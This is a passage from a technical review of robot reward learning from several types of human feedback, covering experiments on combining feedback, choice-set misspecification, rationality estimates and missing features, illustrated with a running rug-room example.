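Mehta and Losey first tested the method with 15 simulated people, who each gave a robot arm six pieces of feedback on how to carry a cup of coffee. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to lower regret than six pieces of any one or two types (p < 0.05). Part of the gain may come from timing. Among the versions with only one or two types, those with corrections but no comparisons did best. The researchers attribute this to the robot relearning between corrections, whereas it received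 all its demonstrations before learning anything.

They then recruited 15 people to teach a real robot arm. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from them, and five to scoop with a cup and pour. Each person used four learning methods and gave six pieces of feedback to each. Behavioural cloning, which copies demonstrated actions, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning each received six demonstrations. A method developed for Atari games received two demonstrations and four comparisons. Mehta and Losey's method again received two of each type.

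The new method had the lowest average regret on all three tasks. Its lead over the adversarial and Atari methods was statistically significant on every task, but its lead over behavioural cloning was significant only when the arm had to keep its distance. Participants also rated it the best learner, but they did not find it significantly easier to give feedback to or report liking the variety of feedback significantly more. The adversarial and Atari methods took over 15 minutes, compared with about 10 for the other two, which may have affected the ratings. Nobody in this study used the new method with only one type of feedback, so the results favour the method as a whole but don't isolate the benefit of mixing types.

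Neural networks that learn without a list of features can do worse than a method given the right list. With 500 simulated people, who each gave one demonstration and ten comparisons, *DemPref* did better than the neural networks when it had all three relevant features. When one was missing, its regret rose as more answers came in, because it fit every answer using only the other two, while the neural networks kept improving.

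### Averaging separate reward models

A simpler approach is to train a separate reward model for each type of feedback and average the models' scores. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tests this with ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. It uses ten simulated environments: six with robots that walk, run or swim, one with a robot arm and three with driving tasks. Each data set contained 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, except those for the two types based on descriptions, which each contained 10,000 clusters of similar situations.

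No people took part; the researchers generated the feedback from a known reward function and from agents already trained on it. A rating was a segment's total reward sorted into one of ten bands. For a correction, an expert agent replayed the segment from the same starting point, and the researchers kept the result only if it scored higher. A description gave the average true reward of a cluster, which is much more direct information than most people could provide. This may help explain why the descriptive types generally did best, though demonstrations did better in the swimming task.

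Averaging all six reward models matched the best single feedback type for a simulated running cheetah, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than a typical single type and sometimes did worse. The researchers also tried giving less weight to models with more uncertain predictions, but they suspect the uncertainty estimates were unreliable. In preliminary tests, combining a few selected types worked better than combining all six.

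One problem with averaging is that separately trained models may use different scales. In the rug room, suppose one model learns w = 3 and another learns w = 0. If both use the original scale, their average scores are 1 for the direct path and 2 for the detour, so the robot goes round the rug. If the second model's scores are ten times larger, the averages become 19 and 11, and the robot crosses the rug, even though the larger scale adds no information.

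The study also measured the correlation between each learned reward and the true one, and found that it hardly predicted how well an agent trained on the learned reward would do. With a four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the trained agents fell well short of the expert. With a simulated humanoid, agents came close to the expert even though the correlation was lower, especially when the reward came from demonstrations.

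A learned reward with a low correlation can still be useful, because potential shaping, for example, can lower the correlation without changing the optimal policy. A high correlation is measured only on recorded behaviour, so an agent in training may still find states where the learned reward is wrong. Developers who check a reward model only by its agreement with held-out data could therefore reject a useful model or accept a bad one.

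### One shared reward with a probability for each type

Baur and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the averaging study, instead learn a single reward function from all the feedback at once. In their method, MAVRL, a neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action. Training maximises

Σₘ E[log P(Dₘ | R)] − λ · KL(q ‖ p)

Here Dₘ is all the feedback of type m, and R is a reward function drawn from the network's current distribution, q. The first term is large when the feedback is likely under those rewards. The second penalises q for moving away from the prior, p, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A further term keeps the rewards consistent with a second network, which estimates the long-term value of each action. The formulas for demonstrations and stops depend on these estimates.

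Comparisons and demonstrations use Boltzmann formulas, and stops use the hazard model described earlier. Ratings need a different formula, because Jeon and colleagues' scheme doesn't connect a score to the reward. Baur and colleagues place cutpoints along the reward scale and assume that the person gives score k when the trajectory's reward, plus some noise, falls between two of them:

P(k | R) = F(ψₖ − R(ξ)) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R(ξ))

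F is the S-shaped logistic function, and the ψs are the cutpoints. Suppose the rug's owner rates the direct path as bad, fair or good, with cutpoints at −1 and 3. The path is worth 4 if w = 0 and −2 if w = 3. The probability that w = 3 starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.991 if the rating is "bad", falls to 0.009 if it is "good", and stays at 0.5 if it is "fair".

With this approach, the amount of each type of feedback and its assumed noise determine how much a rating counts relative to a demonstration, so nobody has to choose that weighting directly. Somebody still has to set the noise assumptions or estimate them from data.

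The table compares MAVRL with averaging separately trained models. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land safely.

| Environment | MAVRL, all four types | Separate models, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 100.0 | 54.9 |
| Grid with one distant goal | 100.0 | 94.1 |
| Grid with traps | 95.3 | 47.3 |
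| Lunar Lander | 93.5 | 59.9 |

On the grids, MAVRL also did about as well as or better than a Bayesian method that samples many possible reward functions, and it took about 5 seconds instead of 155.

These results are good evidence against simple averaging, but weaker evidence that more types of feedback are always better. In Lunar Lander, the policy trained from demonstrations alone scored 115.7, higher than both the policy trained from all four types (93.5) and the one trained on the true reward. The combined model also had more data than any single-type model. On the grids, it learned from 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 runs watched for stops and one demonstration, while each single-type model had only the data of its own type.

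Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test with the same total amount of feedback for every combination, with 256 pieces for Lunar Lander and 64 for each of the other environments. They tuned the split between types by how well the resulting policies scored on the true reward, which a developer working with real people couldn't do. Even with this advantage, mixtures often did worse than a single informative type on the grids, although some pairs did very well. On the control tasks, such as Lunar Lander, mixtures matched or beat the best single type.

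A reward function can also be closer to the true one without producing better behaviour. Baur and colleagues measured closeness with the EPIC distance, which ignores potential shaping and changes of scale. In the grid with one distant goal, the closest learned reward was at a distance of 0.380 and led to a score of 82.3. The reward learned from all four types of feedback was slightly further away, at 0.383, but led to a score of 100.0.

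### Faulty feedback and changed environments

Using several types of feedback should protect the robot if one is unreliable. Baur and colleagues tested this by making one type much noisier than the model assumed. For stops, they instead changed how readily the simulated supervisor intervened. In the cliff and distant-goal grids, the combined model kept at least 90% of its original score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were faulty, while models trained on a single faulty type kept as little as 10%.

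Faulty demonstrations did the most harm, leaving the combined model with 38% to 50% of its original score, even though it had only one demonstration. Corrupting all four types of feedback at once left it with 43% to 50%, so the demonstrations accounted for most of the damage in these two grids.

One demonstration may have had such a large effect because the model assumed β = 10 for demonstrations, while the simulated demonstrator's true β was 0.1. Joint learning can correct a faulty source only if the model doesn't assume too high a β for that source. In the rug room, an owner with w = 3 and β = 0.1 would demonstrate the direct path 27% of the time. A robot that used this β would lower the probability of w = 3 only from 0.5 to 0.401. A robot that assumed β = 10 would multiply the odds against w = 3 by e⁴⁰, and it would need 19 comparisons in favour of the detour, interpreted with β = 1, to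 bring the odds back to even.

The researchers also changed the environments after learning the rewards and retrained the policies without further feedback. When they made the robot's actions increasingly random on the grids, or changed the lengths of the double pendulum's two parts, policies based on all four types of feedback generally lost less performance than those based on one. In Lunar Lander with stronger gravity and wind, policies based on all four types again did worse than those based on demonstrations alone.

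Like the averaging study, this one simulated all its feedback from a known reward function. Apart from the corruption tests, the simulated people also behaved as the model assumed. The faulty demonstrations were mostly random, whereas real people may make the same mistake every time. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who can't reach the far side of a table, so all their demonstrations stop short of the goal. More demonstrations would only make the robot more confident in the wrong goal, but the same person could recognise the right trajectory in a comparison. Mehta and Losey suggest that a robot could use such disagreements between types of feedback to work out which types to trust, though they have not built one that does.

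## Why methods for one type of feedback fail on another

Baur and colleagues infer a single reward function from four types of feedback, but they had to write a separate formula for each type. Without such a formula, a method built for one type seldom works on another. For example, the earlier correction methods that Ngui and colleagues review all assume that the person moves the robot. If the rug's owner drags the rug out of the way instead, nobody has pushed the robot, so the update by Bajcsy and colleagues compares the robot's plan with itself and leaves every weight unchanged.

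Algorithms, such as a procedure for training a neural network, carry over between types of feedback fairly well. Models of the person, meaning the assumptions that turn an action into evidence about the reward, mostly don't, because people have different options and make different mistakes depending on the type of feedback they give. Reusing a learned reward function in a new environment is a separate problem, which depends mainly on how much could be learned about the reward in the first one.

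### Options the person never had

Any model of the person that uses the Boltzmann formula needs a choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging kept them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

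Suppose the owner in the rug room has an off button but can't reach the robot to push it. They stop the robot after its first step on the direct path, which should raise the probability of w = 3 from 0.5 to 0.991. If the robot wrongly assumes that the owner could also have pushed it onto the detour, the probability rises only to 0.888. The detour is worth 2 and stopping is worth −1, so under this assumption even an owner with w = 3 would press the button less than 5% of the time. The robot therefore gives more weight to the possibility that the owner pressed the button by mistake.

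Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from such errors in four simulated grids with lava. A simulated person picked the best demonstration from their own choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. The table gives the robot's average regret relative to a robot that knew the right choice set. A negative number means the error happened to help.

| Robot's assumed choice set | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
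|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real options missing, some false ones added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.228 |
| Some real options missing, some false ones added | No | 2.059 |

When the person could choose the best option, the effects of using too small a set and too large a set cancelled exactly. Swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one error into the other, so every harmful case has a helpful counterpart. The figure of 2.059 comes from a few extreme cases among 24 tests, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. The median regret was 0 for every kind of error.

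In the extreme cases, the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set, so the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose an owner with w = 3 has to steer the robot with a clumsy joystick that allows only the direct path or a wobbly path that takes 6 steps and crosses 4 rug cells. The owner takes the direct path because the wobbly one is worse. If the robot uses the correct choice set, it raises the probability of w = 3 slightly, to 0.532. If it assumes the owner chose between the direct path, the detour and standing still, it lowers the probability to 0.018.

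A robot's assumed choice set can also be wrong because it includes options that never occurred to the person. In another test, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only demonstrations that ended at the goal, although staying away from the goal would have avoided the lava. The robot's regret was 0.666. In the rug room, suppose the goal is equally likely to be worth 8 or 3, and the owner considers only which route to take to it. Demonstrating the detour then gives no information about the goal's value, but a robot that assumes the owner also considered standing still raises the probability that the goal is worth 8 from 0.5 to 0.923.

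### Too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards a large choice set, so that real options are less likely to be missing. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring towards a small one. They proved that, if people make no mistakes, a robot that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that assumes too few at worst learns nothing. For example, if the owner demonstrates the detour and the robot assumes that the only alternative was the longer detour, the probability of w = 3 stays at 0.5.

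In the joystick example, the smaller choice set works better. Adding the wobbly path to the robot's choice set, so that it includes everything the owner could do, raises the probability of w = 3 only from 0.018 to 0.020. The robot reaches the correct 0.532 only if it removes the detour and standing still from the set.

Jonnavittula and Losey's results on confidence also conflict with those of Freedman and colleagues. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof implies that too small a choice set makes the robot less certain than it should be, whereas Freedman and colleagues found that it tended to make the robot overconfident. One possible reason is that the proof assumes a very large β. In that limit, removing an option removes an inequality that the reward function must satisfy, which can only leave more reward functions possible. At β = 1, removing an option can instead make the robot more confident.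 After a demonstration of the detour, for example, removing standing still from the choice set raises the probability of w = 3 from 0.881 to 0.892.

Jonnavittula and Losey build a small choice set by starting with the person's own demonstration. They add versions with random errors, versions that need fewer joystick movements, and versions in which the person holds the joystick steadier. Waiting for people to reveal the limits of what they can do would take too long. For example, a user with β = 5 who can either tilt a mug or turn it upside down has at most a 29% chance of turning it upside down even once in 50 demonstrations.

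Ten students then taught a robot arm three tasks with a joystick. The method led to lower regret than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and participants rated it higher. However, the tasks favoured the method because the researchers had made the right behaviour impossible to demonstrate. In one task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the coffee it was carrying. If people can show what they want, the small choice set would waste some of the evidence.

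Both recommendations come from studies of demonstrations alone. When someone stops a robot, their choice set depends on where they are standing and how quickly they have to act, so a method based on joystick movements doesn't apply.

### A different β for each type

The Boltzmann formula can describe many types of feedback, but a β that fits one type may not fit another. If the owner picks the detour over the direct path, the probability of w = 3 rises to 0.892 at β = 1 but only to 0.632 at β = 0.2. Ghosal and colleagues found that people answered comparisons almost perfectly but made many mistakes when they had to demonstrate with slippery controls.

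Their proofs explain why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If the person picks the best option, the true reward function remains one of the best explanations whatever β the robot assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose an owner with w = 3 picks the direct path by accident. The robot's probability that w = 3 then falls from 0.5 to 0.341 if it assumes β = 0.2, to 0.020 if β = 1, and to about two in a billion if β = 5.

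Estimating β for each type of feedback can prevent much of this harm. Ghosal and colleagues gave a simulated person four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. With the resulting estimate of β, the robot learned new rewards about as well as if it had known the true value.

Those simulated people made random mistakes of the kind the formula describes. The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases, who demonstrated the behaviour that seemed best to them given their bias. Some were short-sighted, some judged an experience by its most intense moment, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. Estimating β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism or pessimism. Even where it helped, the robot often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

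One reason is that the best-fitting β can depend on the reward function. It was similar across reward functions for short-sighted people, so an estimate from one task was useful in another, but it varied much more for optimistic people. A β estimated from demonstrations can therefore be unreliable even for other demonstrations, which makes it a poor predictor of how someone will answer comparisons.

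### Preferences the robot has no feature for

Methods sometimes fail because the person cares about something the robot doesn't measure. Suppose a dog sleeps beside the 6-step detour, so the owner always prefers the 8-step one. The robot's only features are the goal, the steps and the rug cells. No value of w can explain the owner's choice, because neither path touches the rug. If the robot is also unsure of the step cost, it may infer that the owner prefers longer paths.

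In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot infers β together with the weights. If no set of weights makes the person's behaviour look sensible, low values of β become the most probable, which is a sign that the robot's interpretation is unreliable. Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the method fixes the length of the weight vector to make values of β comparable.

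In the dog example, suppose the step cost is known and the robot initially gives β = 0.1 and β = 1 equal probability. If the owner chooses the longer detour once, the probability of β = 0.1 rises to 0.791, and after five such choices it reaches 0.999. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the feedback. However, a low β can also mean that the owner is careless. A careless owner with β = 0.1 would pick the shorter detour 55% of the time, so five choices of the longer one suggest a consistent reason. The estimate of β doesn't capture that consistency.

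Bobu and colleagues applied this idea to both demonstrations and corrections, but each needed its own algorithm. For demonstrations, the robot had time to compare the person's path with 1,500 sampled trajectories and update a probability for each combination of weights and β. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the task was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a high β and the right weights. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body, a distance the robot had no feature for, β was low for every set of weights.

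The warning failed when a missing feature was correlated with a known one. When the person was in a different position, some paths that kept the cup away from them also kept it away from the laptop. The robot then became confident that the goal was to keep the cup away from the laptop.

For corrections, the full calculation was too slow to run while somebody was pushing the arm. Bobu and colleagues replaced it with an estimate based on wasted effort:

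β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. If the only known feature is the arm's height, most of the effort in a hard sideways push does nothing to change it, so β̂ is low. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that a known feature explains the push, and uses that probability to scale its usual weight update.

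For the conversion, the researchers collected training data from twelve more people and recorded which feature each person was trying to correct. Another study with twelve participants compared the scaled update with one always applied at full strength. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, scaling reduced regret (p = 0.001). Across the whole study, participants also reported less unintended learning with scaling. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. The general form of the model of the person therefore carried over from demonstrations to corrections, but corrections required a different algorithm and new training data.

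Giving the robot more features makes it less likely that one is missing, but makes a missing one harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues point out that a large enough set of reward functions will contain one that explains almost any single action, so the robot needs more varied feedback to tell that no reward function in the set explains all of it.

### What each method needs to know

Even with a correct model of the person, a method may need information that another method never had to collect. The table combines Jeon and colleagues' groundings with the requirements of the methods in earlier sections. An optimal action value is the total reward from taking an action and then behaving optimally.

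| Type of feedback | Needed to connect it to trajectories | Needed to calculate its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Nothing more | The total reward of both trajectories |
| Rating | Nothing more | The cutpoints between scores |
| Demonstration | Nothing more | Optimal action values, or a set of alternative trajectories |
| Correction | The robot's plan and a rule for spreading the push along it | The features of the path, and a planner fast enough to run during the push |
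| Improvement | The robot's original trajectory | The total reward of both trajectories |
| Stop | The path the robot would have taken | The total reward of halting and of continuing, or optimal action values |
| Reward and punishment | The behaviour the person expected | The total reward of the actual and expected behaviour |
| Language | A grounding from sentences to trajectories | The other things the person might have said |
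| Proxy reward | The training environment and a planner | The behaviour that other possible proxies would have produced |
| Initial state | The dynamics of the environment | The length of the past and its possible starting states |

A method for learning from comparisons can add up the rewards along two trajectories, but it can't learn from a house's initial state, because that requires inferring what people did there before the robot arrived. Optimal action values also take a lot of computation, since they depend on the whole reward function and must be recomputed whenever the robot's estimate of it changes.

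Even models of the same type of feedback can have different requirements. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among whole trajectories. Ghosal and colleagues treat it as a series of choices among actions, because a person can't select a whole trajectory in advance when actions have uncertain results. Their model requires action values, while Jeon and colleagues' model requires a sum over trajectories instead.

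One way to reuse an algorithm is to convert the feedback into a form it already accepts. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trains reward models on six types of feedback with two loss functions. For ratings and descriptions, the model predicts a score. For the other four, it learns which of two items is better. A demonstration becomes a comparison in which the expert's behaviour is preferred to random behaviour. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than comparing the expert's behaviour with other imperfect runs.

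This conversion removes the need for a planner or action values, but it can discard much of the evidence. Suppose the owner demonstrates the detour and the random trajectory is the wobbly path across 4 rug cells. Comparing the two raises the probability of w = 3 from 0.5 to 0.667. The full demonstration raises it to 0.881 because the owner also passed up the direct path, which the comparison leaves out.

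Baur and colleagues avoid such a conversion by keeping a separate formula for each type of feedback. The rest of their training procedure works for a new type once somebody has written a formula for its probability. That formula still contains a model of the person giving the feedback, and the researchers have not written or tested one for corrections.

### Little shared data from real people

To find out which parts of a model transfer, researchers need the same people to give several types of feedback about the same preferences. Large shared data sets of this kind appear scarce. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* reports that Yuan and colleagues described five types in 2024 but collected human data for only two. Mehta and Losey's fifteen participants gave three types, and Ghosal and colleagues' seven participants gave two.

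In January 2026, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* released human ratings of trajectories from two simulated robots, along with the reward each trajectory earned in its environment. Researchers can use the data set to check people's judgements against a known reward, but it covers only one type of feedback. According to its documentation, people also used the rating scale differently, so the same score from two people may not mean the same thing.

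Simulated feedback is a poor substitute for human feedback when testing whether a method for one type works on another. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* uses the same noise scheme for all six types and recommends human studies to find realistic noise levels for each. If people make different mistakes when they demonstrate than when they rate, such a simulation can't show whether a method would handle the difference.

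### One form for every inequality

The best case for transfer comes from the limit of large β, where Larian and colleagues write demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops as the same kind of inequality between trajectories. An algorithm that uses these inequalities doesn't need the feedback type as an input, so their teaching method could choose among all four types with the same procedure.

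This makes the algorithm reusable if the reward is linear, the features are known and the person makes no mistakes. But somebody must first interpret the person's action by deciding which trajectory it favours and which alternatives the person rejected. For demonstrations, the method must also calculate the features that would follow from each alternative action.

A wrong choice set can do even more damage in this limit. Stopping the robot after its first step implies −1 ≥ 4 − 2w, or w ≥ 2.5. If the robot wrongly assumes that the owner could have pushed it onto the detour, the stop also implies −1 ≥ 2, which is false for every w. At β = 1, the same error only lowered the probability of w = 3 from 0.991 to 0.888. The contradiction does reveal that an assumption is wrong, whereas the robot with β = 1 would continue without detecting the error.

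### Learning to interpret people from examples

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to predict the reward from behaviour, using examples for which the reward is already known. Nobody has to write a model of the person, so the method doesn't need a choice set, a value of β or a rule that connects a gesture to a trajectory.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that researchers generally can't infer both what people want and how they choose from behaviour alone. An owner who always takes the direct path might have w = 0 and choose the best of the three paths, or have w = 3 and choose the worst. To rule out one of these explanations, researchers need an assumption or data from people whose reward they know.

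In this method, one part of the network turns a few trajectories into a list of numbers that describes the task. Another part uses that list to predict the reward of a given state. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards. The labelled states need not appear in the trajectories, so they can cover places the robot will visit only later.

The clearest test involved a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it to a goal. The example trajectories only reached towards the goal, as if pointing, and did not demonstrate the task. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.822, where 0 is the starting distance from the goal and 1 is the goal itself. A policy trained on the true reward scored 0.903, and three imitation methods scored 0 or less. A Boltzmann model applied to the arm's movements would probably infer the wrong reward from these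 gestures, because pointing towards the goal earns little of the reward for completing the task.

The method can also handle consistently wrong behaviour. If people always reach towards the mirror image of the goal, the network can learn to reverse the error. Random errors are harder to handle because they destroy information. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the inferred reward approaches the best estimate the behaviour allows.

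Getting enough data is the main practical obstacle. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 trajectories and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. The table shows how the score fell with less data when the example trajectories showed the arm circling a wrong position.

| Training data | Reaching a goal | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
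| 80 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The researchers scripted all of this behaviour and took the rewards from the simulator, so the results don't show how much data real people would have to provide. The inferred reward also sometimes had false peaks in regions with few labelled states, and the robot could exploit these peaks when it explored there.

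The theorem also requires people to behave the same way during training and in use. In the rug room, suppose a network learns from many owners who have only an off button. Those with w = 3 stop the robot after its first step 73% of the time, and those with w = 0 stop it 0.7% of the time. From these frequencies, the network can learn that a stop means w = 3 with probability 0.991. If it is then used with owners who can also push the robot onto the detour, the correct probability is 0.888, but the network will still give 0.991 because it has implicitly learned the training owners' choice set, even though no one specified it.

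The same training procedure could work for pushes, stops or gestures, but a network trained on gestures has no basis for interpreting a stop. Each new type of feedback needs its own examples with known rewards. Researchers could get these from real people by assigning participants a reward function, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β. But someone told to care about a rug may be slower to reach for the off button than someone who owns it.
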